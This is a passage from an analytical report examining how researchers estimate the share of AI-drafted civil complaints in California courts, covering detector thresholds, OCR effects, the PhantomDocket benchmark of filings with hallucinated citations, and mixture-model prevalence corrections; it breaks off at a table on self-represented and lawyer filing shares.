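Detectors score long documents passage by passage, so someone must decide how many flagged passages are enough to flag the whole document. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculated the share of passages in each book that Pangram did not label human-written. It classified a book as having "no AI text" only if there were no such passages, and as having "substantial" AI text if they made up more than 25 percent. According to *IdeaLens*, Pangram's own technical report uses the stricter 50 percent rule that Desai and colleagues applied.

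The rule that a single flag is enough becomes risky when a document is long. As an illustration, suppose that a person wrote a complaint of 40 passages without AI, and that each passage has a 5 percent chance of a false flag, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, so

chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The detector correctly classifies 95 percent of human-written passages, but it would still flag 87 percent of human-written complaints with 40 passages if one flagged passage were enough. With the same passage scores, requiring more than a quarter of the passages to be flagged (at least 11 of the 40) would reduce the chance of a false flag to about three in a million.

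A complaint's length also affects the result. With the same 5 percent error rate per passage, a human-written complaint of five passages has a 23 percent chance of at least one flag. If a court's complaints grew longer, its AI use would seem to rise even if nobody used AI. Lawyers' complaints may also differ in length from those of self-represented litigants, which could create a false difference in AI use between the two groups.

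The passages in a real complaint are not independent. A complaint with six legal claims may repeat the "incorporates by reference" paragraph six times, and a detector that flags it once will probably flag it each time. Such repetition concentrates the false flags in fewer complaints. If all 40 passages in a complaint always received the same result, only 5 percent of human-written complaints would have any flag. Under these assumptions, the true figure would lie between 5 and 87 percent, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

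With a strict rule, by contrast, boilerplate can hide AI drafting even if the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose a chatbot wrote the 15 passages that tell the plaintiff's story, and the plaintiff copied the other 25 from a template. A perfect detector would find AI text in only 37.5 percent of the complaint, so a 50 percent rule would classify the complaint as human-written, although the chatbot wrote nearly everything specific to the case.

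None of these rules is correct for every purpose, so a researcher has to test them on filings of known origin.

### Scanned pages and extracted text

A detector such as Pangram needs text, but a court file is usually a PDF. A program can normally copy the text from a PDF created on a computer. A scanned page is a picture, so it requires optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program identifies letters from their shapes. Both methods can alter the text before the detector scores it.

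*SnapJudge* tested Pangram 4 on the same passages from mathematical papers as original source files, text extracted from PDFs, and text recovered by OCR. The table shows the percentage of passages from the five most advanced AI models that Pangram 4 caught, first with its standard labels and then with a threshold adjusted to allow one false alarm per thousand human passages.

| Input | Ordinary paragraphs, standard labels | Ordinary paragraphs, adjusted threshold | Proofs, standard labels | Proofs, adjusted threshold |
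|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source file | 79.7% | 90.8% | 36.3% | 87.5% |
| Text extracted from PDF | 69.4% | 87.1% | 32.4% | 65.6% |
| Text recovered by OCR | 66.0% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The detection rate fell at each step, most of all for proofs with the adjusted threshold, where OCR cut it from 87.5 to 50 percent. The researchers explain that OCR can insert symbols that AI models commonly use into human writing. This makes some human passages look more like AI, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms rare, and the detector misses more AI text.

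These tests used mathematical text, and the results for proofs probably overstate the danger for complaints, which rarely contain the formulas that extraction badly damages. The results for ordinary paragraphs are a closer comparison, though even those paragraphs could include some mathematics. For them, the loss from OCR was about 14 percentage points with the standard labels and 5 with the adjusted threshold.

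California's court rules require line numbers in the left margin of a complaint, and an extraction program may insert those numbers into the middle of sentences. Stamps, signatures and crooked scans can add more errors. The *SnapJudge* researchers trained their detectors on pages with line numbers and watermarks so that they would learn to handle them. Their text detector caught 86 percent of AI-written proofs after OCR, compared with 88 percent from extracted text, so training can remove most of the loss in accuracy.

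Scanning could distort comparisons between groups as well as the total. If self-represented litigants file on paper more often than lawyers do, a larger share of their complaints will go through OCR. A detector that is less accurate on scanned text would then miss more of their AI drafting and make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

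## Building a set of filings known to involve AI

To measure how often a detector misses AI drafting in court filings, a researcher needs filings known to involve AI. Court records don't identify these filings, because clerks don't record how a document was written and most litigants have no reason to volunteer it. Researchers call independently established facts, such as a filing's real origin, "ground truth."

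Text known to be written by humans is much easier to find than text known to involve AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a researcher can safely treat a complaint from 2019 as human work. A complaint from 2026 could be either, so its date doesn't show whether AI was used. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* took its human controls partly from web pages that predate 2022, but relied on separate labeled collections for AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* had the same problem with college applications. The researchers could measure false alarms on old essays, but because they did not know which applicants had used AI, they could not estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed.

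### The trouble with laboratory complaints

One way to build the set is to have a language model write a thousand complaints. Every complaint would be correctly labeled as AI-written, and the researcher could choose the court, the type of claim and the model.

But the researcher would have to guess how litigants use chatbots. A tenant might paste in a lease, some emails and a half-finished letter, ask for several rounds of changes, and then rewrite the parts that sound wrong. A complaint generated from a single instruction, without these revisions, is probably easier to detect. Georgetown Law's response to the federal study of complaints cites research in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. It also cites research that found lower accuracy on documents mixing human and machine writing.

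The detection rate for laboratory complaints would therefore depend heavily on the recipe, and nobody knows which recipe litigants follow.

### Real filings with fabricated citations

The Stanford researchers looked for documents that real litigants had written with AI and filed in court. According to Stanford HAI, their breakthrough was to use filings with hallucinated citations, errors so bad that AI must have been involved. They combined cases from Damien Charlotin's database with control filings to create PhantomDocket, a benchmark, which is a collection of examples with known answers used to measure how well a program performs. Focal News reports that the researchers calibrated their tools on nearly 1,000 real filings in which judges had flagged fake citations.

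These filings reflect the models, instructions and editing that litigants actually used, so the researchers did not have to guess at these. However, the researchers did not observe the drafting, so they know that AI was very probably involved but not how much of the text it wrote.

### How a case enters the database

Charlotin set up the database in April 2025. Before a case enters it, a litigant normally files a document containing a hallucinated citation, and the opposing side or the court checks the citation and cannot find it. The judge then usually asks the filer to explain and discusses the problem in a ruling. Charlotin finds some rulings himself, and he credits many entries to people who sent them in.

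Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, though he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He also says the database is not meant to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

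For each case, Charlotin records the court, the date of the ruling, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of error and any sanction. Most entries link to the ruling, and anyone can download the list as a spreadsheet (eDiscovery Today, 2025).

A detector must be run on the filing itself, however, and a ruling may quote only the false citations. Someone has to use the ruling to find the case in the court's records, identify the document that contained the error, and obtain a copy. The published accounts consulted for this report do not explain how the Stanford researchers did this or how they selected their nearly 1,000 filings.

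The database was large enough. It listed 138 cases in early June 2025 and, according to Cronkite News (2025), 486 worldwide by October, including 324 from US courts.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases as of the start of June 2026. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reports 1,492 US cases as of October 10, out of 2,184 worldwide. The worldwide total had reached 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries by November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson (2026) in *GauntletScore*.

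Newer models still invent citations, so such cases keep appearing. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that citation hallucination rates did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Researchers can therefore keep adding recent filings to a benchmark like PhantomDocket. This matters because AI writing style changes with the models.

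### Who files hallucinated citations

About 60 percent of the US cases in June 2026 involved self-represented litigants and 40 percent involved attorneys, according to UNC Law Library. A few involve other people, and Cronkite News counted two judges among the US cases in October 2025.

The most detailed breakdown of the lawyers comes from Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not take part in the PhantomDocket study. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from the database in which courts or opposing lawyers had attributed errors in an attorney's filing to AI, or suspected it. She read the court orders, looked up the lawyers' firms, and counted 129 firms and government offices:

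| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

About 90 percent were solo practices or small firms. Pfefferkorn did not compare the figures with the number of lawyers in practices of each size or how many documents they file, so the figures do not show that lawyers in small practices or working alone are more likely to file hallucinated citations. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a false citation before filing.

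The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 64 of the 114 cases and defendants in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases. Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases from the same download that involved self-represented litigants.

This mix of people suits a study of complaints fairly well. Plaintiffs write complaints, and the Stanford researchers wanted to compare self-represented plaintiffs with those who have lawyers. The database has plenty of examples from both groups but very few from large firms, so a detection rate measured on these filings could be wrong for complaints those firms write.

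Five lawyers account for 12 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and one of them was responsible for four in 30 days. Filings by the same person are likely to share phrases and formatting, so they provide less information about AI writing than the same number by different people. A careful test would put all of one person's filings either in the set used to tune a detector or in the set used to measure its errors. The published accounts consulted do not say whether the researchers did this.

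### What the control filings have to match

Stanford HAI calls the controls "carefully crafted", but the published accounts consulted do not give their number, sources or matching criteria. According to HAI, the calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates how many filings resemble those with hallucinations more than those written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so at least some of the human-written examples presumably predate it.

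Poorly chosen controls could make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose all the filings with hallucinations were motions by self-represented litigants and all the controls were complaints by lawyers. A program could separate the two groups perfectly by recognizing the numbered allegations in the complaints, without learning anything about AI. It would then label nearly every complaint human-written. To prevent this, the controls should resemble the filings with hallucinations in document type, court, subject and whether the filer had a lawyer.

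The date is harder to match. Old filings were reliably written by people, but they cite older decisions and describe older events, and a detector might use those differences instead of writing style. Recent filings avoid that problem but may contain AI text, even if they have no fake citations. As an illustration, if a fifth of the 2025 control filings were AI-drafted, a perfect detector would appear to have a 20 percent false positive rate.

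### Telltale signs and the first detector results

The filings with hallucinations were "rife with novel telltale signs", according to Stanford HAI. The published accounts consulted do not list those signs. HAI does give heavy use of em dashes as an example of a sign of AI writing in general.

Many complaints cite no decisions, so hallucinated citations would be a poor sign of AI drafting in them. For the estimate to work, the signs have to appear in ordinary prose and come from the model rather than from the kind of person who submits unchecked citations. A self-represented litigant may use unusual headings or capital letters with or without a chatbot. Well-matched controls would show whether such habits were already common before 2022.

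Neither Pangram nor EditLens worked well on these filings without extensive tuning. That is surprising given Pangram's results on general writing, but it fits the detectors' poor results on mathematical proofs.

The detectors may have missed AI-written prose because it was legal writing, which would justify lowering the threshold for legal documents. Or the filers may have written much of the prose themselves and taken only the citations from AI. In that case, a low score would be correct, and some of the benchmark's labels would be wrong for testing whether detectors recognize AI-written prose. Each explanation could be true of some filings.

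### How strong the evidence of AI use is

For most cases in the database, AI use is inferred from the error. Pfefferkorn found the tool identified in only 34 of her 114 cases. In an early May 2026 version of the database, Charlotin names a tool for just 4 of the 50 newest entries, and lists it as "Unidentified" for another 4 and "Implied" for the remaining 42.

The strength of the inference depends on the type of error. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five types:

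- The cited case does not exist.
- The citation leads to a real case, but not the one named.
- The page number is wrong for the quotation or point.
- The quoted words do not appear exactly in the case.
- The case is real but does not support the argument.

People made most of these mistakes long before chatbots existed. A tired lawyer can copy the wrong page number, misquote a sentence or overstate what a court decided. But it is much harder to invent a whole decision by accident, with plausible parties, a court, a year and a volume number. Several invented decisions in one filing are therefore very strong evidence of AI use, considerably stronger than a single inaccurate quotation.

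Of the 50 newest entries in May 2026, 42 list at least one fabricated source, usually a court decision. Five of the others list false quotations, one lists only a misrepresented case, and two give no type of error. If PhantomDocket contains a similar mix, most of its filings cite fabricated sources, the stronger kind of evidence. Focal News describes the researchers' filings as having fake citations but does not say whether the researchers excluded cases with only false quotations.

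### AI research in a human document

Even when a filer certainly used AI, the filing's text may not be AI-assisted. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case, which the court reviewed in October 2026, where a filer admitted relying on an AI tool from Westlaw, a legal research service, for legal propositions and not checking them. A lawyer could write an entire motion, ask such a tool for supporting cases, and paste in some that do not exist. The motion would qualify for Charlotin's database, but a human would have written nearly all of its text.

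Of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, 6 involved Westlaw's tools and 3 involved LexisNexis's. The writing assistants Grammarly and ProWritingAid were involved in one case each. ChatGPT can draft a whole document or just answer a question, and some of the legal products can also draft, so identifying the tool doesn't show how much of the filing the tool wrote.

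Filings of this kind make a detector look less accurate than it is, because the benchmark counts a correct "human" result as a miss. Lowering the threshold to catch them might cause the detector to flag ordinary legal prose. Reading a sample of the filings would help only a little, because people can't reliably recognize AI writing by eye. Admissions by the filers would be better evidence. Some rulings include an explanation of how the error happened, and researchers could use those cases to check whether detectors do better on text that the filer admits AI drafted.

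### Careless users and careful ones

The database lists people whose errors somebody caught, so it will almost never include a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft, checks every citation and rewrites the weak paragraphs.

People who don't check whether a cited case exists probably also leave more of the chatbot's wording in place. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on how people write with chatbots, uses an overlap score that could measure this difference. The score is based on how much of a submission matches a chatbot's response word for word, and would range from near 0 for a litigant who rewrote everything to 1 for one who pasted in a whole answer. Calculating it for a court filing requires the litigant's chat history.

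If PhantomDocket contains mainly filings by careless AI users, a detector tuned on it will perform better on those filings than on carefully edited AI-drafted complaints. It would then miss some of the edited complaints, and the estimated prevalence would be too low. Human-written filings that contain AI research cause the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

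The difference between careless and careful users may be smaller for complaints than it first appears. Even a very careless user won't leave a fabricated case citation in a complaint that cites no cases. Many self-represented plaintiffs also have little reason to rewrite a fluent draft, and may worry that their changes would make it worse. The hallucination cases could represent these plaintiffs fairly well, but probably represent lawyers less well, since lawyers have professional reasons to edit and can recognize a bad argument.

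Whether anyone notices an error also depends on the opponent. CalMatters reported that in the State Farm case, the homeowner's lawyers found the hallucinations in the insurer's filings. A tenant without a lawyer would be less likely to look up the landlord's citations, and a defendant who never responds won't check anything. The database therefore probably overrepresents disputes in which both sides take part and at least one knows how to check a citation.

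### From briefs to complaints

Hallucinated citations mostly occur in filings that cite cases, such as motions and briefs. According to Law360, the filings that led to the State Farm sanction were motions, which ask a judge to decide something during a lawsuit. Several rulings in Charlotin's database strike out a brief or a motion. These documents argue about the law, comparing earlier decisions and explaining why one side should win. A complaint, by contrast, mainly gives the plaintiff's account of events in numbered paragraphs and lists the elements of each claim.

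A model may write differently in complaints than in briefs. Signs of AI drafting that appear in the transitions of a legal argument may be missing from a list of dates and payments, and a factual narrative may contain other signs that are rare in briefs. The share of complaints among PhantomDocket's filings would help show how serious this problem is, but the published accounts consulted do not include it.

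The courts differ as well. Of the 50 newest entries in May 2026, 46 are from the United States. Of these, 34 come from federal courts and 12 from state appeals courts or supreme courts. None comes from a state trial court like those in Santa Clara and San Francisco. This is a small sample from about two weeks, and trial court rulings may be underrepresented because they are harder to find. Still, it suggests that many known AI filings come from courts with different rules, cases and litigants from the ones in the study.

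A direct test of the detector would require state trial court complaints from people who had disclosed how they used AI. Court self-help centers could ask plaintiffs for permission to compare their chatbot conversations with the complaints they filed. Even a few hundred such complaints would show how well a detector tuned on PhantomDocket works on the documents the study set out to measure.

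## Turning detector scores into a share of filings

The Stanford researchers used filings of known origin to see how a detector scores AI-assisted and human-written text. They then used a method they call ScoreMix to work out what share of AI-assisted complaints would produce the scores they found in 2026. Stanford HAI says ScoreMix calibrates the output of AI detectors and reports the prevalence of filings "more similar to the hallucinated filings than to those written before ChatGPT".

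The method estimates the percentage of complaints drafted with AI from detector scores for three groups: filings with hallucinated citations, filings from before ChatGPT, and the complaints of unknown origin. The published accounts consulted do not give the formula, the detection and false positive rates after calibration, or a margin of error for the results. The method's name and HAI's description suggest a mixture model, a standard technique that treats the scores of an unknown group as a blend of the scores of two known groups. Readers can examine the assumptions behind that technique without the study's formula.

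### Correcting a count of flags

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to find out how common a disease is. Some healthy people test positive, and some sick people test negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, examine the standard correction, which works equally well for detectors. Every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm, so

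flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving this for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a detector flags 625 of 2,000 complaints, or 31.25 percent. Tests on filings of known origin have shown that it catches 80 percent of AI-assisted text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text. The estimate is

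(0.3125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.2625 / 0.75 = 0.35

or 35 percent. This is easy to check. If 700 of the complaints are AI-assisted, the detector flags 560 of them. It also flags 65 of the 1,300 human-written ones, for a total of 625.

The detector would flag 5 percent of the complaints if nobody used AI and 80 percent if everybody did. It flagged 31.25 percent, which is 35 percent of the way from 5 to 80.

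The correction can produce the same estimate from very different counts, such as those the researchers got by changing a detector's settings. Suppose again that the true prevalence is 35 percent. A strict setting that catches 27 percent of AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones would flag about 10 percent of all complaints. A lenient setting that catches every AI-assisted complaint but also flags 97 percent of human ones would flag about 98 percent. With the right error rates for each setting, the formula gives 35 percent in both cases.

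The lenient setting would still be nearly useless in practice because its two rates are only 3 percentage points apart. The formula divides by that difference, 0.03, so a one-point error in the flagged share changes the estimate by 33 points. With the strict setting, the same error changes it by about 4 points. Edwards and colleagues show that the correction remains valid even for a test that is positive more often in healthy people than in sick ones. The correction fails completely only if the two rates are equal.

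The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, a flagged share of 3 percent would imply a prevalence of about −3 percent, and a flagged share of 85 percent would imply 107 percent. Edwards and colleagues devote an appendix to whether the error rates and the observed share are compatible. A result slightly outside the range of 0 to 100 percent can be due to chance, but one far outside it means that the error rates do not apply to the documents being tested. Wrong error rates can also produce a plausible answer.

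### Why the detection rate matters

The correction requires both a false positive rate and a detection rate. Shah and Levy's study of federal complaints had only the first, which was close to zero. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the study found AI-generated text in one in five complaints now.

If the detector catches every AI-assisted complaint, about 20 percent of complaints are AI-assisted, and if it catches only half, about 40 percent are. The Stanford researchers used filings with hallucinated citations to estimate how often the detector catches AI-assisted legal text.

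The nearly 1,000 filings that Focal News reports are enough for a fairly precise estimate. As an illustration, suppose that researchers measure the 80 percent detection rate on 1,000 filings with hallucinations and the 5 percent false positive rate on 1,000 controls. They then apply the detector to 2,000 complaints. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, chance affects the three measurements and the final estimate as follows:

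| Measurement | Result | Margin of error | Effect on the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | ±2.5 points | ±1.2 points |
| False positive rate | 5% | ±1.4 points | ±1.2 points |
| Flagged share of complaints | 31.25% | ±2.0 points | ±2.7 points |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.2² + 1.2² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.2 points

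The estimate would be 35 percent with an interval of about 32 to 38 percent. Collecting more filings with hallucinations would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of complaints. The interval would be wider if the same few people had written many of the known filings.

This interval accounts only for random error. It relies on the assumption that the detector makes errors at the same rates on the 2026 complaints as on the known filings, and a larger sample would not make that assumption more likely to be true.

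### Using the scores instead of the flags

A threshold discards information. With a threshold of 0.7, a complaint that scores 0.71 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. A mixture model avoids this loss by using the scores themselves.

The simplest version uses only averages. In another invented example, filings from before ChatGPT have an average score of 0.10, filings with hallucinated citations average 0.70, and the complaints from 2026 average 0.31. If the 2026 complaints are a blend of the two kinds, then

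prevalence = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.21 / 0.60 = 0.35

The estimate is again 35 percent. The formula is also the same, because a flagged share is an average that counts each flagged complaint as 1 and every other complaint as 0.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a study of AI use in government documents, describes a similar method from 2024 that estimates what fraction of a large collection of text a language model has substantially modified. It uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the fraction that would make the observed text most probable. For peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text.

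A fuller mixture model compares the whole range of scores as well as the averages. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a detector that can give only three scores. The percentages below are invented but match the averages in the example above:

| Score | Filings from before ChatGPT | Filings with hallucinated citations | Blend with 35% AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 20% | 62.25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 13.5% |
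| 1 | 5% | 60% | 24.25% |

Each figure in the last column is a weighted average of the two before it. For the top score, the calculation is 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 60% = 24.25%. A researcher doesn't know the 35 percent share in advance, so a program tries different shares and keeps the one whose weighted averages come closest to the scores of the 2026 complaints.

A mixture model is slightly different from assigning each complaint to the known group it resembles more and counting the results. In the table, scores of 0.5 and 1 are both more common among the filings with hallucinations than among those from before ChatGPT. A simple count would therefore treat 15 percent of the pre-ChatGPT filings as AI-assisted, even though none are. A mixture model would put their AI-assisted share at zero. HAI's description could fit either procedure, but the name ScoreMix suggests a mixture model.

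The formula can mislead when complaints are only partly AI-drafted. Suppose every plaintiff had a chatbot write half of the complaint, and every complaint scored 0.40, midway between the two known averages. The formula would give 50 percent. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of text written by AI, which is what the peer review study measured, but a poor estimate of the share of complaints containing AI-assisted text, which would be 100 percent. The published accounts consulted do not describe how ScoreMix handles partly AI-drafted complaints.

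### If ordinary AI-assisted complaints score lower

The calculation assumes that ordinary AI-assisted complaints get about the same scores as the filings with hallucinations. They may well score lower, because the people who filed them may have edited more carefully and because complaints differ from briefs.

If ordinary AI-assisted complaints average 0.50 instead of 0.70, the same 2026 scores imply a much higher prevalence:

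(0.31 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.21 / 0.40 = 0.525

About 53 percent of the complaints would be AI-assisted, and the original estimate of 35 percent would miss a third of them.

The share of complaints at each score can sometimes reveal this problem. Suppose the three-score detector gives 30 percent of ordinary AI-assisted complaints a score of 0, 40 percent a score of 0.5 and 30 percent a score of 1, for an average of 0.50. If these complaints make up 52.5 percent of the total, about 26 percent of all complaints will score 0.5, compared with 13.5 percent in the 35 percent blend. A researcher would notice that the blend fits badly and that the complaints include a group unlike either known one.

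But the problem can also be impossible to detect from the scores. Suppose that two-thirds of the AI-assisted complaints score exactly like the filings with hallucinations, and that people edited the other third so thoroughly that they score exactly like human work. The average is again 0.50, but now the 35 percent blend fits perfectly, even though the true prevalence is 52.5 percent.

The error can also go the other way, because some filings in the hallucination group may be human-written apart from their citations. Suppose that a fifth of the filings in the group are human prose with an average score of 0.10. The others must then average 0.85 to bring the group's average to 0.70. If ordinary AI-assisted complaints also average 0.85, the estimate becomes

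(0.31 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.21 / 0.75 = 0.28

or 28 percent. Human-written filings in the hallucination group therefore make the estimate too high, while careful editing of ordinary complaints makes it too low. The two errors would cancel if ordinary AI-assisted complaints happened to average 0.70 after all.

Newer models that imitate human writing better could distort the trend. If the prevalence stayed at 35 percent but the average score of AI-assisted complaints fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the average for all complaints would fall from 0.31 to 0.24. A researcher who still used 0.70 would then estimate a prevalence of only 23 percent and wrongly conclude that AI use had fallen by a third. To prevent this, the researchers would have to keep adding recent filings to PhantomDocket.

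### If human-written complaints score higher

The other assumption is that human-written complaints in 2026 score the same as those from before ChatGPT. Nobody has a collection of 2026 complaints that are certain to be human-written, so this is difficult to check. If the average for human-written complaints has risen from 0.10 to 0.16, the estimate becomes

(0.31 − 0.16) / (0.70 − 0.16) = 0.15 / 0.54 ≈ 0.28

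An increase of 0.06 is enough to lower the estimate from 35 to 28 percent because it applies to all the human-written complaints, which are the majority in this example.

Light corrections by a chatbot could cause such an increase, because detectors often flag lightly corrected text that still counts as human-written. If 15 percent of human-written complaints were corrected this way and scored 0.50 on average, while the rest stayed at 0.10, the overall average would be 0.16. People might also pick up phrases from the AI text they read, or copy from another litigant's AI-drafted complaint.

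The average can change even if nobody writes differently. Suppose human-written complaints average 0.06 when a lawyer files them and 0.26 when a self-represented litigant does. If self-represented litigants file 20 percent of the human-written complaints, the average is 0.10. If they file half, it is 0.16. A shift that large is unlikely in a few years, but a smaller one would still change the average somewhat.

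Detectors' bias against non-native English speakers is one reason to expect different scores for the two groups, as Georgetown Law's response to the federal study suggests. In an appendix, Edwards and colleagues discuss the general problem of differential misclassification, which occurs when a test's error rates vary between groups.

The effect on an estimate depends on how common AI use is. Take a detector with a detection rate of 80 percent, and suppose that its false positive rate for self-represented litigants is really 12 percent instead of 5 percent. The invented figures below show how much this would change the estimate in a year with little AI use and in a year with a lot:

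| Share of complaints flagged | Estimate with a 5% false positive rate | Estimate with a 12% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 60% | 73% | 71% |

Using the wrong false-positive rate would nearly double the estimate for the first year and make the later growth look smaller than it was. The error matters much less in the second year because few human-written complaints remain for the detector to flag by mistake. Calibrating the detector separately for self-represented litigants and lawyers would fix this, provided there were enough known filings from each group. It is unclear from the published accounts consulted whether the researchers did so.

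A researcher could partly test for changes in human writing by using complaints from before ChatGPT. Those from 2018 would serve as the human group, and the researcher would estimate the prevalence of AI drafting for each year up to 2022. Every estimate should be close to zero, since there was practically no AI drafting in those years. If the average human score had already risen from 0.10 to 0.16 by 2022, the calculation would give a prevalence of 10 percent, which the researcher would know was wrong.

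HAI reports a share near zero for Santa Clara in 2022. That is reassuring if the researchers kept those complaints out of the calibration group. If they included them, a result near zero was almost guaranteed, because the method compared the complaints with themselves. Either way, the test cannot detect changes that began after ChatGPT's release, including those AI caused.

### Whether the estimates are conservative

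HAI describes the study's estimates as "calibrated, robust, and conservative". A conservative estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. HAI does not explain why the estimates are conservative, but it is probably because ScoreMix would miss some of the AI-assisted complaints that look more like human work than like the filings with hallucinations.

The claim is plausible but depends on how both kinds of complaints score in 2026. The table shows the prevalence implied by the same average score of 0.31 under different assumptions:

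| Average score of ordinary AI-assisted complaints | Human-written complaints average 0.10 | Human-written complaints average 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 28% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 35% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 53% | 44% |

If ordinary AI-assisted complaints average 0.50, the average for human-written complaints would have to reach about 0.21, more than twice its original level, before 35 percent became an overestimate. Even if the human average has risen to 0.16, the true prevalence is 44 percent. But if ordinary AI-assisted complaints score as high as the filings with hallucinations, any rise in the human average makes the 35 percent estimate too high.

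The claim is probably safer for lawyers, who are more likely to rewrite a chatbot's draft, than for self-represented litigants, whose complaints could score as high as the filings with hallucinations. But if most self-represented plaintiffs use AI, a moderate rise in the scores of the remaining human-written complaints would not change the estimate much.

A researcher who wanted a safer minimum could assume that every AI-assisted complaint gets the highest possible score of 1. In the example, the estimate would then be

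(0.31 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.23

Chance aside, the true prevalence was at least 23 percent unless human-written complaints had come to score higher than before. Calculating this minimum doesn't require any filings with hallucinated citations. *The New Pro Se* was similarly cautious with federal complaints, reporting only the increase over the share flagged before chatbots. However, such a minimum may be far below the true figure.

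### Checks on the method

An estimate is robust if it stays about the same when researchers make different reasonable choices in the analysis. The published accounts consulted do not describe the study's robustness checks or give their results, so the word "robust" is hard to evaluate.

The most informative check would be to repeat the calibration with different detectors and settings. The uncalibrated counts varied greatly, and a good correction should bring them close together. If one setting gave a corrected prevalence of 34 percent and another gave 37 percent, for example, the choice of setting would hardly matter. Unrelated detectors would provide a stronger test than Pangram and EditLens.

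Researchers can also test a mixture model on a blend whose proportions they already know. They could set aside some of the known filings during calibration, mix 350 that contain hallucinations with 650 written by humans, and check whether the method estimates an AI-assisted share of about 35 percent. Repeating this with other proportions would show whether it works as well at 5 percent as at 70 percent. Since the AI-assisted filings in the blend would all contain hallucinations, a good result would not show that the method works on more carefully edited complaints.

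The researchers could also check the estimate by changing which filings represent AI-assisted text. They could leave out cases with only false quotations, or use only complaints and no briefs. If leaving out the false-quotation cases raised the group's average score from 0.70 to 0.75, the estimate in the example would fall from 35 to 32 percent. A much larger change would mean the result depended heavily on which hallucination cases they chose.

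## What the study found, and how it compares with counts in federal courts

Stanford HAI reports that hardly any of the 2022 Santa Clara County complaints the researchers examined showed signs of AI drafting, but over a third of those from 2026 did. The rise was steepest among plaintiffs without lawyers. According to Focal News, the share of their complaints in the county with such signs rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of the complaints filed by lawyers also showed signs of AI drafting.

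The study covers four state courts, but the published accounts consulted for this report name only Santa Clara and San Francisco. They do not give the number of complaints examined or separate results for the other two courts. Their only figure for a year between 2022 and 2026 is the 19 percent.

Nobody can calculate a margin of error without sample sizes, but the 53-point increase among self-represented plaintiffs is too large to be due to chance unless the samples were tiny. With only 100 such complaints from each year, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 points in 2024 and 9 points in 2026.

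### What "more than a third" covers

KQED applies the figure to civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026. The study came out on November 19, so its 2026 data can't cover the full year. KQED's wording doesn't make clear whether the share exceeds a third in each county or only in the two combined. HAI's statement confirms that it does in Santa Clara, but San Francisco's share could be somewhat below a third.

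The published accounts consulted do not explain why the researchers left out debt collection cases, but the exclusion makes sense. Banks and companies that buy unpaid debts file large numbers of lawsuits, usually through law firms that put a new name, account number and balance into the same template. Ordinary office software could do this long before ChatGPT. A count that included these cases would mostly measure how many debts went to court that year.

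Suppose that 400 of 1,000 complaints are for debt collection and none of those are AI-assisted. If 36 percent of the other 600 are AI-assisted, that makes 216 complaints, or 21.6 percent of the court's total. The number of AI-assisted complaints could also jump by hundreds if a single busy firm had a chatbot rework its template.

Excluding debt collection cases mainly affects the figure for lawyers, because lawyers file most of them. Focal News does not say whether its breakdown by type of filer excludes these cases, as the overall figure does. If the breakdown includes them, the share among lawyers' other complaints could be well above a third.

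### How the two groups add up

The overall share is an average of the two groups' shares, weighted by how many complaints each group files. If s is the proportion of complaints that self-represented plaintiffs file, and lawyers' share is 33 percent, then

overall share = 72% × s + 33% × (1 − s)

The published accounts consulted do not give s for Santa Clara. The table shows what different values would imply:

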